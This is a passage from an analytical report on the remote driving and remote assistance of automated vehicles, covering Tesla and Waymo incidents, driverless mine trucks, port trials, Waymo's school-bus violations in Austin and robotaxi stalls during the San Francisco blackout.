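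A car stopped in a freeway lane is probably above both thresholds, while one at the end of a quiet residential street is probably below both, because hardly anyone drives there and nobody drives fast. So on safety grounds, Tesla should have left the Houston car where it was, whether its operators had driven 1,000 times or 10,000. There may be other reasons to move a car from such a place, such as a blocked driveway, but they have more to do with convenience than safety.

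Waymo's 2 mph recovery tool is meant for the more dangerous situation. According to the company's letter to Senator Markey of February 17, 2026, the tool is for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. The agent prompts the car forward a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. Moving 15 meters would take about 17 seconds, which is a long time in a live lane but much shorter than the wait for a recovery crew.

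The Houston scenario involved the same speed as Waymo's tool but very different circumstances, although Electrek suggests the two are almost exactly alike. Waymo intends its tool for a place where a stopped car could be hit at 65 mph, and the agent can't steer freely toward another obstacle. In Houston, the car was on a dead-end road and the operator drove it across a slope.

As of February 2026, Waymo had not used the tool outside training, so there is no evidence of how well it works in traffic. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, but this shows little about how safely either company could drive remotely, since neither allows its staff to do so in normal service. Their practice does suggest that a robotaxi company can manage without routine remote driving. In May 2026, Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars and Tesla fewer than 100, according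 to WIRED. However, some Waymo cars must wait for a crew when remote advice fails.

### What a speed cap can and cannot do

Low speed limits the damage. The January crash at 9 mph involved about 20 times as much energy as a 2 mph crash with the same car. The only injury in the five remote-driving crashes happened at 8 mph.

Another Tesla feature, Actually Smart Summon, lets owners call their car to them across a parking lot with a phone. NHTSA had counted 97 crashes and no injuries when it closed its investigation of the feature in April 2026 (*Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts*, 2026). It linked the damage to the system's limited view of its surroundings, blocked cameras and parking gates. If those crashes are typical, fewer than about 3 in 100 cause an injury. But low speed did not prevent the crashes, and parking lots lack the traffic of a public street, where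 a slow car can still pull out in front of a fast one.

A lower speed cap can prevent some mistakes by giving the operator more time. With a reaction time of 2 seconds and a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car travels about 9 meters before it starts to brake at 9 mph, compared with about 2 meters at 2 mph. An operator who noticed the fence or the barricade late might have stopped in time at the lower speed. Tesla's operators may need more than 2 mph to cross a junction or climb a steep driveway, but few recoveries from an alley or a dead end should require 10 mph, which allows 25 times as much impact energy as Waymo's 2 mph limit.

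A speed cap helps much less when the operator can't see the obstacle or misjudges the gap. Three of Tesla's five crashes happened at 2 mph or less. To prevent crashes like these, the car would have to check the operator's commands against its own sensors and stop before touching something. This is hard because operators sometimes take over when the software wrongly treats a harmless object as an obstacle. Tesla could still program the car to stop before touching anything solid, and have the operator leave the car where it is when the gap is too narrow and nobody is in danger.

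## Remote control in mines, ports, yards and other closed sites

Closed sites have many tasks in which remote operation carries fewer risks than having the driver in the vehicle. In TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs*, Kalaiyarasan and colleagues concluded that remote operation best suits such tasks. In a mine, for example, a truck can slide off a wet ramp or roll over with the driver in the cab. By contrast, when a Tesla operator drives a stuck robotaxi from an office, hardly anyone is safer because the driver's seat is empty.

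Closed sites also let the company running them control much of what makes public roads unpredictable. The public stays out, and vehicles repeat known routes, usually at low speed. The company can run its own wireless network and, if something goes wrong, suspend the whole automated fleet.

A rough calculation shows that the safety benefit of emptying the cab depends on the share of injuries suffered by drivers. Suppose truck drivers suffer four of every five injuries in a mine's truck crashes. With nobody in the cab, the trucks could crash five times as often before injuries rose. If drivers suffered only one in five injuries, the trucks could crash only 25 percent more often. City streets are closer to the second case, because many of the people at risk are on foot or in other cars.

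### Driverless haul trucks

Haul trucks carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports that there were 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The trucks drive themselves, so control-room staff mostly provide remote assistance, such as assigning destinations, planning routes and dealing with trucks that have stopped.

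One controller described looking after about 25 trucks, with a colleague to help plan the work. That is fewer vehicles per person than Waymo's 43, but controllers at several mines often worked up to six hours without a break.

Estimates of how much safer driverless trucks are differ widely. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that incidents involving haul trucks at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia fell by more than 90 percent over the four years in which the mine introduced them. But the study they cite, *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), found that driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours, 11 percent fewer than the 968 for trucks with drivers.

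Both figures could be right. A mine's overall rate can fall for many reasons, including better driving by the remaining drivers, so the direct comparison is better evidence about the trucks. That comparison may still be biased against driverless trucks, because recordings can reveal incidents that people don't report. In one case, a mine learned from replays that someone had driven a light vehicle through an intersection less than 10 meters from a turning driverless truck and told nobody.

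Incident rates also do not show how badly people were hurt. In May 2018, a driverless truck in Western Australia slid on a wet ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto the side of its cab. Three months later, a driver lost control of a loaded truck on a ramp at night, hit an earth bank and died, according to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* from WorkSafe WA, the state's workplace safety regulator. The accidents had different causes, but the first truck had no driver in it who could have been killed.

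### The people who remain on site

In a mine closed to the public, people still drive water carts, graders and pickup trucks among the driverless trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 incidents involving driverless haul trucks that the state regulator summarized between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, someone drove another vehicle into a truck's planned path, and seven of those ended in a collision. In another ten, a truck lost its grip on a wet road.

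An instruction from the control room led to one of the collisions, in August 2014. An operator directed a truck to turn right at an intersection and loop around to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground, and the driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck would turn. The truck was going about 40 km/h (25 mph) and could not stop in time. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* records minor injuries to the water cart driver and serious damage to the truck.

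The operator's instruction made sense on the map. But people in a control room cannot see road conditions directly, so they depend on colleagues in the pit to report a missing sign or a slippery ramp.

Mines give other drivers a screen that shows where the trucks are about to go. The screen helps only if the driver reads it correctly and at the right moment. One water cart driver misread a truck's position and stopped 3 meters from it. Another driver came within about 4 meters of a truck while looking down at the screen.

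### When the network fails

A driverless haul truck stops when it loses its connection. Stopping is usually safer on a closed site than on a public road, where a member of the public may be following close behind. Two incidents in 2019 show that the truck can be dangerous when it starts again.

In February, a reversing truck stopped when it lost its Wi-Fi connection. After coverage returned, it detected a parked truck behind it and stayed still, but then backed into the parked truck. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect a communications fault, although the mining company's chief executive denied that the automation had failed.

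The second incident, in December, put people at risk. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how a trailer that provided wireless coverage broke down and two driverless trucks stopped. The mine sent two workers to drive them away. Meanwhile, staff switched off other nearby vehicles that had lost their connection. The system keeps a safety zone around any vehicle it has lost contact with, and these zones had been holding the trucks in place. When the last zone disappeared, both trucks sounded their horns and moved off while the workers were trying to board. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear.

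WorkSafe WA (2025) advises mines to consider moving such trucks by remote driving, or by having them follow another vehicle. Remote driving could have kept both workers away from the trucks, and it was probably possible, because investigators found that the two trucks had never lost their own connection. If they had, a remote driver would have been cut off, and someone would still have had to walk up to them. A backup network would therefore protect recovery crews as well as production.

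### Bulldozers and underground loaders

Mines also use remote driving for machines that are harder to automate. An operator in a control room drives an underground loader into the broken rock to fill its bucket. The loader then drives itself to the dump and back. At the Northparkes mine in Australia, one person could run four loaders, but crews found that too tiring and settled on three.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found no reports of injuries involving automated loaders, which they attribute partly to keeping people out of the tunnels where the loaders run. Automating the loaders also spares operators vibration and collisions underground. Keeping people out can still fail, and mines have started automated machines in a closed area while people were at another rock face inside it.

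Remote operators at the Northparkes mine kept driving loaders into the tunnel walls, much as Tesla's operators have hit a dumpster and a parked SUV. The mine solved this using the laser scanners the loaders already carried for navigation. The operator's display now changes color when a wall is close, and the loader brakes by itself if it is about to hit one.

A bulldozer accident in New South Wales in 2019 shows how little a remote supervisor may notice. A trainee was watching three bulldozers that mostly drove themselves. The display showed four camera views of the selected bulldozer and smaller views of the others. While the trainee was looking for a fault in one bulldozer, another reversed into an excavator with a person at the controls. It pushed the excavator about 1.5 meters into the base of a rock wall and kept driving at it. The bulldozer stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact.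 The excavator operator was unhurt.

The mine banned manned machines from a bulldozer's working lane, but the excavator had moved into one. The supervisor was supposed to be a second safeguard. The cameras showed the excavator, but the trainee had three machines to watch and was busy with another.

### Ports and truck yards

Driving a truck around a port is much less dangerous than driving one in a mine, so remote driving removes less danger in ports. The European Union's 5G-Blueprint project, which tested remote driving in the Netherlands and Belgium until the end of 2023, was mainly a response to a shortage of drivers. Its safety case depends on low speeds and keeping people away from the vehicles.

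*Performance Validation Strategies for 5G-enhanced Transport & Logistics* (Slamnik-Kriještorac, Vandenberghe and colleagues, 2023) describes tests at the Dutch port of Vlissingen. Remote drivers drove at 15 km/h (9 mph), the limit in that part of the port. Another test area had a limit of 25 km/h (16 mph) because pedestrians and terminal vehicles might cross at any time. At one terminal, the project kept remotely driven vehicles separate from staff. Video took an average of 22 milliseconds to cross the network and commands took 4.

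On public roads, the project used "shadow mode", in which the remote driver steered and braked but the vehicle's controls did not respond to the commands. Tests of cars following each other at up to 90 km/h (56 mph) used this mode, so they provide evidence about the network and the software but not about how safely anyone could drive remotely at that speed.

The project also tested parking a tractor and trailer at a loading dock. This is difficult for a driver in the cab, who sees little behind the trailer and must stop within 10 centimeters of the right position. A remote operator also has a rear camera. In *Automated Docking of Tractor Semitrailer with Driver in the Loop* (Kural, Muthakana and colleagues, 2023), software did the maneuver at no more than 5 km/h while a remote operator watched and could overrule it. In 16 attempts, the trailer ended up an average of 6 centimeters to one side,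 but in four of them it was off by more than 10 centimeters.

The software's steering commands traveled over the same 5G link as the operator's, so a lost connection would have cut off both. At 5 km/h, this matters little if the truck brakes automatically, because it would stop in about 30 centimeters with the firm braking that Brettin and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

The public record of these trials contains little evidence of how often remote driving leads to accidents. *Next generation connectivity for enhanced, safe & efficient transport & logistics*, the project's final summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists the vehicles and technical achievements but not the number of incidents or the distance driven. Sixteen parking attempts in a day are also far too few to reveal a rare but serious failure.

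A private network can remove only a minor part of the delay, as in the Modena tests. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test on a private network in Hungary, where the network accounted for about 30 of the 120 milliseconds of delay.

Reliability is a better reason to have a private network, because ordinary ones can drop out. According to Martel Innovate's *Showcasing cross border teleoperation breakthroughs and tracing the way ahead*, a typical 4G user loses the connection for a minute or more at a national border, and 5G-Blueprint cut this to less than 200 milliseconds. At 90 km/h, a vehicle travels 1.5 kilometers in a minute and 5 meters in 200 milliseconds. Connected Automated Driving's *White paper from 5G-Blueprint, 5GMED and 5G-ROUTES projects* puts the three projects' best results at about 100 milliseconds, but says that current commercial networks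 cannot guarantee an unbroken connection across borders.

### The first steps onto public ground

Some remote driving has long taken place on public roads without much controversy. The most common kind is remote-control parking, in which a driver gets out and uses a phone or another device to move the car into a tight space. According to the Law Commission, the driver must stay within 6 meters and keep the device activated throughout. If the driver lets go, the car stops. These systems originally did not let the driver steer, but United Nations rules now allow remote steering at low speed.

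Hauliers use remote control for very long loads, such as wind turbines. One person drives the truck from the cab while another steers the rear wheels around difficult bends from the roadside or an accompanying vehicle. The second person can see parts of the load that the driver cannot.

Pavement delivery robots have remote staff who may be far away and depend on cameras. The robots are light and slow, and some respondents to the Law Commission thought criminal penalties for misleading a regulator about the robots' safety would be disproportionate. But the robots share the pavement with pedestrians, who have nothing to protect them in a collision. Starship's figures on how often its staff intervene do not show how often its robots hit anyone.

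Nuro's R2X delivery vehicle was designed for public roads. It had no room for people, and US rules limit vehicles of its class to 25 mph. When NHTSA granted the vehicle's exemption in 2020, it counted on the remote operator as a fallback and accepted that the operator could stand in for a driver when Nuro certified that the vehicle met federal standards. The decision settled a legal question about a vehicle with no driver's seat, without establishing how well a remote operator could drive it. By 2026, Nuro did not let its remote staff drive.

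At 25 mph, the R2X would have been as fast as the mine truck that hit the water cart. Several respondents to the Law Commission opposed any remote driving of vehicles without automation on public roads. A less strict rule would allow it only if the driver can see the vehicle directly and the vehicle goes no faster than walking pace. At 5 km/h, a driver who takes 2 seconds to react can stop in about 3 meters, and doesn't rely on a camera that might miss a child behind the car.

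Such a rule would allow remote parking and steering a long load at a crawl, but not Vay's rental deliveries or any other service that depends on driving from an office. It would greatly reduce risk but remove nearly all the commercial value of remote driving. The limit would be sensible for a company with no evidence that it can drive safely from a distance, but if it were permanent, it would also exclude a company that had such evidence.

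### What carries over to a public street

The table compares the conditions that protect people on a closed site with those on a public street.

| Condition on a closed site | On a public street |
|---|---|
| The public stays out | Disappears. |
| The company trains everyone nearby and can suspend its whole automated fleet | Disappears for other road users. The company can stop only its own vehicles. |
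| The company runs its own network | Mostly disappears. Vehicles usually share a commercial network with everyone else. |
| Vehicles follow known routes | Survives in part. The company can map the streets, but others can block them without warning. |
| Vehicles move slowly | Survives if the company accepts a low limit, but the traffic around them may be fast. |
| A stopped vehicle is usually out of harm's way | Depends on the place. It may be true of a dead end but not of a freeway lane. |
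| Remote control removes a person from serious danger | Mostly disappears. Robotaxi passengers stay on board, and an empty car on a slow street spares its driver only a small risk. |

A city lacks the first two conditions, which is the main reason a mine's incident rate is a poor guide to safety there. About a third of the incidents in Western Australia began when a person drove into a truck's path, although site rules covered how that person drove and many of the vehicles people drove had a screen showing where the trucks would go. Other road users in a city have no such screen, and many of them are children or visitors.

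Technical safeguards carry over better to public roads. A robotaxi company could copy the automatic braking of the Northparkes loaders and the parking control that stops the car when the driver lets go. A car getting out of a dead end at walking pace could check for the operator's signal twice a second and brake firmly if the signal was missing. It would then travel about a meter after losing the connection.

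## Waymo in Austin: a wrong answer from a remote assistant

Automatic braking protects against a lost signal, but not against a wrong answer sent over a working link. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a question about it to a human remote assistant. The assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while students were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

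### Six vehicles pass a bus

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the event from video. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way and a 35 mph limit. The bus's red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. Texas law required oncoming traffic to stop as well.

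The Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by on the Waymo car's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A vehicle behind it became the sixth to pass the bus. The wrong answer may therefore have let two vehicles pass, since the driver behind could not easily have moved forward while the Waymo car was stopped.

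School Bus Fleet's headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings, which are preliminary. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause or explained why the assistant answered "No". CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the investigation will likely take 12 to 14 months, so a final report is unlikely before 2027.

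The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the error. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" does not show which part the assistant got wrong. The assistant may also have seen other traffic passing and concluded that nobody needed to stop. Latency is unlikely to explain the error, because the bus was standing still and its stop arms stayed out.

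### How an answer reaches the car

According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the automated driving system (ADS) starts each exchange with a remote assistant by sending a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available assistant certified for that type of task, which may be as simple as checking whether a car is clean or may involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. The assistant usually answers within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. This keeps the work short, but the assistant has not seen how the scene developed, because assistants do not watch the cars between requests.

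About 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, half in Arizona or Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. A US-based Event Response Team of Waymo's most experienced staff handles collisions and dealings with the police. Overseas assistants need a Philippine driver's license, good English and training in local road rules. Their location has worried some senators, but the assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so requiring all staff to work in the United States would not have prevented the error.

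The staffing figures also allow a rough upper limit on how often answers lead to injury. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 working hours a week, during which Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles. If we assume that each assistant answers one request every five minutes, they would give about 140,000 answers a week, or 35,000 per million miles. Even if wrong answers caused all of Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, fewer than 1 in 50,000 answers would end in an injury. At that assumed pace, if 1 answer in 1,000 were wrong, assistants would make about 140 mistakes a week, nearly all without injuring anyone.

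To prevent mistakes, Waymo requires assistants to pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they have retrained. In 2025, the standards organization TÜV SÜD audited the program and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. The audit is good evidence of careful procedures, but it doesn't show how often assistants are wrong. Waymo measures both their correctness and their handling time, and these can conflict, because an assistant who looks at a bus for another ten seconds is more likely to be right but slower to respond.

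### Why the car accepted the answer

Waymo says its ADS can refuse unsafe advice, but this protects mainly against hazards that the car's sensors can detect, such as a cyclist in its path. In Austin, the Waymo car was on the far side of the road from the bus, and the NTSB describes nothing in its way. The danger was that a child might step out. The car also had a legal duty to wait, but that duty depended on the fact it was relying on the remote assistant to determine.

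The ADS's power to reject an answer helps little in such a case, because the more reliable the assistants are, the less reason the ADS has to overrule them. Suppose the ADS estimated a 50 percent chance that the signals were active, and assistants get such questions wrong 1 time in 100. After a "No", that chance falls to 1 percent. For the estimate to stay above 50 percent, it would have to have started above 99 percent, and then the ADS would have had little reason to ask.

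The ADS could treat the assistant's answer as probably right and still keep the car stopped. If passing a bus that is loading children is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should wait unless the chance that the bus's signals are active is below about 1 in 1,000. A 1 percent chance is ten times too high. Waymo has not explained how its software weighs an assistant's answer against the harm that a wrong answer could cause.

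In a similar case in January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light because a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. In both cases, a human caused a dangerous maneuver without steering or braking the car. Red lights and stop arms protect people who may not be in the car's path yet, so checking for obstacles is a poor substitute for obeying them.

### What the software did on its own

Whether the assistant made the car less safe in Austin depends on what the car would have done without an answer. Waiting for the bus to leave was clearly safer than driving past it, and would have delayed the car by perhaps a minute or two. A vehicle could have hit the car from behind while it waited, but the law required the traffic behind it to stop too.

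But Waymo's software had not always waited. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo dated November 24, 2025, referred to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to software. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. Some cars then slowed or stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations between late September and mid-November to this fault. It finished installing a fix on November 17 and formally recalled the software in December.

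The recall report does not mention remote assistance. If all 12 citations were among the 19 Austin incidents, that would leave seven in which a remote human might have played a part. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how the ADS or an assistant decides that a car may pass a stopped bus, and requested video of any remote involvement. Waymo has not published a count of incidents involving remote assistance. It also declined to tell Senator Markey about incidents to which remote assistance had contributed, because it considers the details confidential. Motional told the senator that it had had no such crash or near miss.

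The public record therefore confirms a remote human's role in only one of the Austin incidents, the one on January 12. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 by late that month. This is a serious objection to treating the assistant as the main problem. The fault that Waymo describes made cars move off without input from a remote human. In the autumn, a person who looked at the bus and answered "Yes" might have prevented several violations.

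CBS News reported at least four more violations between the correction and January 23. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began a review of the recall on November 9, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it was looking at had happened after the correction. The review will also look for their causes. If the corrected software now stays stopped and asks for help more often, assistants' mistakes could account for a larger share of the remaining violations, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published the causes.

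Waymo says it has had no citations over school buses since March 2026. This is encouraging, though the period includes the summer vacation, when few school buses run.

### Are human drivers any better?

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the cars commit perhaps ten times as many violations as human drivers. Both comparisons depend on how often each kind of driver encounters a stopped bus.

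School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of violations during the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Suppose human drivers committed 5,000 in the months when Waymo's cars committed 24. The two would be equally safe if Waymo's cars made up about 0.5 percent of the vehicles that met stopped buses. If they made up 0.05 percent, Waymo's cars would be ten times as bad, which is Koopman's estimate. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country, but that figure does not show what share of the vehicles meeting stopped buses in Austin are Waymo's. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles has met a stopped bus, but the comparison also requires a count for human drivers.

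Even a favorable result would not excuse the remote assistant's wrong answer on January 12. Some human drivers pass school buses, which is a good reason to replace human driving with a system that stops, but this system had stopped. An average rate would not show whether asking the assistant was worth the risk.

### After a collision in Santa Monica

Eleven days later, another assistant in Novi had a more useful role. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a 9-year-old girl who got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran into the road between queued vehicles. An empty Waymo car traveling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She fell, walked to the curb, and reported minor injuries.

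The assistant had no part in causing the collision and could hardly have prevented it. Waymo says its requests for help are not designed for avoiding collisions, which the ADS has to do alone. By the company's account, the car slowed to less than 6 mph before it hit the girl, and its model estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with that driver. But the model covers only braking from the same speed, and a more cautious driver might have slowed earlier with so many children around. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have done so.

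After the collision, the assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police came. A driver would normally make that call, but nobody was in the car. A crossing guard in the area could also have called for help. On an empty street at night, though, the remote assistant might be the only other person who knew about the crash.

Waiting before moving the car may also have helped. The girl had walked to the east curb, where a northbound car would normally pull over. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a trapped pedestrian had not waited for a human before pulling over. Waymo says its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without an assistant's confirmation, but in Santa Monica the car first stopped in its lane. The NTSB has not said whether the assistant checked where the girl was before directing the car to the curb, so it is too early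 to credit the assistant with preventing a second injury. NHTSA asked where any remote staff were and how much latency there was, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

### Making a wrong answer harmless

The most direct way to prevent the Austin mistake is for the car to stop without asking a remote assistant. When the law requires a stop, a human's answer can't improve on stopping and may be wrong. But the car asked because it could not determine whether the law applied, so the rule would also have to make it wait whenever it might be facing an active school bus.

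The delay would be small. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 5,000 stopped school buses a week, are unsure about 1 in 20, and wait an extra minute each time. The fleet would lose about four hours a week, spread over more than 400,000 rides. The rule would need an exception for a bus that has broken down with its lights flashing, or cars could be stuck behind it all day. After a few minutes, the request could go to the Event Response Team, whose members have more experience and could call the school district.

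Under a less strict rule, any one assistant could tell a car to keep waiting, but two would have to answer "No" before it could go. If each assistant is wrong 1 time in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both would be wrong only 1 time in 10,000. Their mistakes are probably not independent, because both would look at the same pictures. If half of all mistakes come from pictures that would mislead anyone, a second opinion would cut the error rate only to about 1 in 200.

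Better pictures and clearer questions would therefore make a second opinion more useful. A flashing light can be dark in a single frame, so an assistant needs a few seconds of video. The assistant also needs a close view of the stop arms. Waymo could split the prompt, asking first whether the vehicle is a school bus and then whether its red lights are flashing or its stop arms are out. According to School Bus Fleet, the company has worked with the Austin school district to test how the lights look in different conditions. Those tests should help both the software and the assistants.

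Information from the bus itself would not depend on a camera. Koopman suggests that Waymo could use online bus-tracking software to keep its cars away from buses. School Bus Fleet describes a system from the company HAAS Alert that lets buses warn approaching vehicles. If a bus sent a message that it had stopped, the ADS could use this independent evidence to overrule a wrong "No". But buses without the equipment would send no message, so the lack of a message would not mean that a car could pass.

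Retraining assistants after a mistake helps only if somebody notices the mistake. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation, according to Koopman. Waymo logs every exchange between an assistant and a car, so it could have a second person check every "No" to a question about a school bus within a day of the answer. These checks could reveal how often the same mistake happens on streets where nobody else is recording, though they would not have stopped the car on East Oltorf Street.

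In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. Waymo refused. A halt would have kept its cars from passing stopped buses, but some of its passengers would have traveled in ordinary cars, whose drivers have more injury crashes than Waymo's cars and also pass school buses. Koopman mentions another option, putting safety drivers in the cars, who could have seen the stop arms directly. When violations continued after the correction, Waymo had good reason to use safety drivers during school bus hours, or at least to keep its cars off streets with bus stops, until it could show that the cars would stay stopped.

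## The San Francisco blackout: robotaxis waiting for remote staff

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars sent so many requests for help that some waited too long at intersections for a remote assistant to respond.

### A Saturday without traffic lights

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go, then waits for the reply.

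Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorizes robotaxis to carry passengers. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but for about five hours the cars crossed the affected intersections without notable trouble. At around 5 p.m., requests for remote help rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or return them to their depots. The company does not explain why the surge came so late. The sun had just set on unlit streets, which may have made intersections harder to interpret, and traffic may have built up over the afternoon.

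Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as a vehicle standing for at least two minutes and being unable to proceed without outside help. At two minutes or more each, the stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. More than 96 percent of them ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve the car on site, which happened at least 63 times according to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. The SFCTA probably mistook stops for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

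At least three cars hindered emergency services, according to the SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the commission in January of a "small number of instances". Waymo's later filing mentions two cars that first responders moved themselves. Neither the SFCTA nor Waymo reports that the delays harmed anyone. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo, which took almost an hour to respond in one case. Waymo said that the surge had also slowed answers on its hotline for first responders.

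### Could the cars have crossed without asking?

Waymo confirmed in its filing that some cars remained at dark signals because they were waiting for a remote assistant, but it is less clear how many of them could have crossed safely without one.

Many of the waiting cars could probably have crossed without confirmation from remote staff. Cars with the same software crossed thousands of dark signals, and Waymo says its cars recognize such signals confidently in most contexts. It describes the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early days that it had not yet adapted to a larger fleet. Its main remedy was to tell the cars that there was a power cut, so that they would ask less often.

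However, the cars that asked for confirmation were probably at the more confusing intersections. Police were directing traffic by hand at some of them, and Waymo's software has since misjudged that kind of traffic control. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer. Not all of the 1,593 stops were waits for confirmation, since some cars were stuck in traffic or behind another vehicle. Waymo also points out that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it got.

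Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised another possible explanation. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have lost contact with remote staff. That could explain part of the trouble but not the surge in requests Waymo recorded, since a car with no connection could not have sent one.

A rough calculation suggests that the waiting did more harm than good. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 unconfirmed crossings would have ended in an injury crash, and that an assistant's confirmation would have prevented every one. That crash rate is pessimistic, since Waymo's benchmark for human drivers works out to less than 1 injury crash per million intersections, assuming five intersections per mile. At the pessimistic rate, confirmation at all 1,593 stops would have prevented only about 0.16 injury crashes. By comparison, Waymo's cars obstructed at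 least three emergency responses, although neither Waymo nor the city has established which of those cars were waiting for confirmation.

The blackout is therefore the clearest case so far of retained human control reducing some of the benefit of automation. The cars lost time because they depended on remote assistants who were busy. No assistant is known to have made a mistake that day, so the case doesn't fit the usual argument that human control lets human error back in.

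### Remote staff as a queue

A remote assistance center works much like a call center. The number of requests it can answer is

capacity = number of agents / time per request

Suppose 70 agents, about as many as Waymo has on duty across its whole fleet, each take 20 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 3.5 requests a second. If 1,000 cars each reach a dark signal every 30 seconds and ask for confirmation at one in ten of them, they send about 3.3 requests a second, so the agents can just keep up.

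Some requests will have to wait even then, because they do not arrive evenly. In the standard model for call centers, the average wait for a request that cannot get an agent immediately is

average wait = 1 / (capacity − requests per second)

The wait is 5 or 6 seconds at 3.3 requests a second, 20 seconds at 3.45, and 100 seconds at 3.49. Above 3.5, the queue grows without limit. If the cars requested help at 11 percent of dark signals instead of 10, they would send almost 3.7 requests a second, and the queue would grow by about 10 cars a minute. After an hour, about 600 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take nearly three minutes to reach an agent.

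This assumes that 1,000 cars are always moving, as if new ones replaced those in the queue. In a fleet of fixed size, waiting cars reach no more signals, so the fleet sends fewer requests and the queue levels off. A rise from 10 to 11 percent would then do little harm, but a larger one would stop much of the fleet. The table shows where the queue would level off with 1,000 cars and 70 agents.

| Share of dark signals at which cars ask | Time per request | Cars standing still for an answer | Average wait for an agent |
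|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 s | about 65 | under 5 s |
| 20% | 20 s | about 475 | about 2 min |
| 50% | 20 s | about 790 | about 3.5 min |
| 10% | 40 s | about 475 | about 4 min |

The last row may be closest to what went wrong in San Francisco. Even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place within one hour and every car had asked once, the cars would have sent fewer than 2 requests a second. Seventy agents taking 20 seconds per request could easily have handled that. So either requests took much longer than 20 seconds, cars asked repeatedly, or most of the agents were busy with something else. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it had for each car.

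### How many operators a fleet needs

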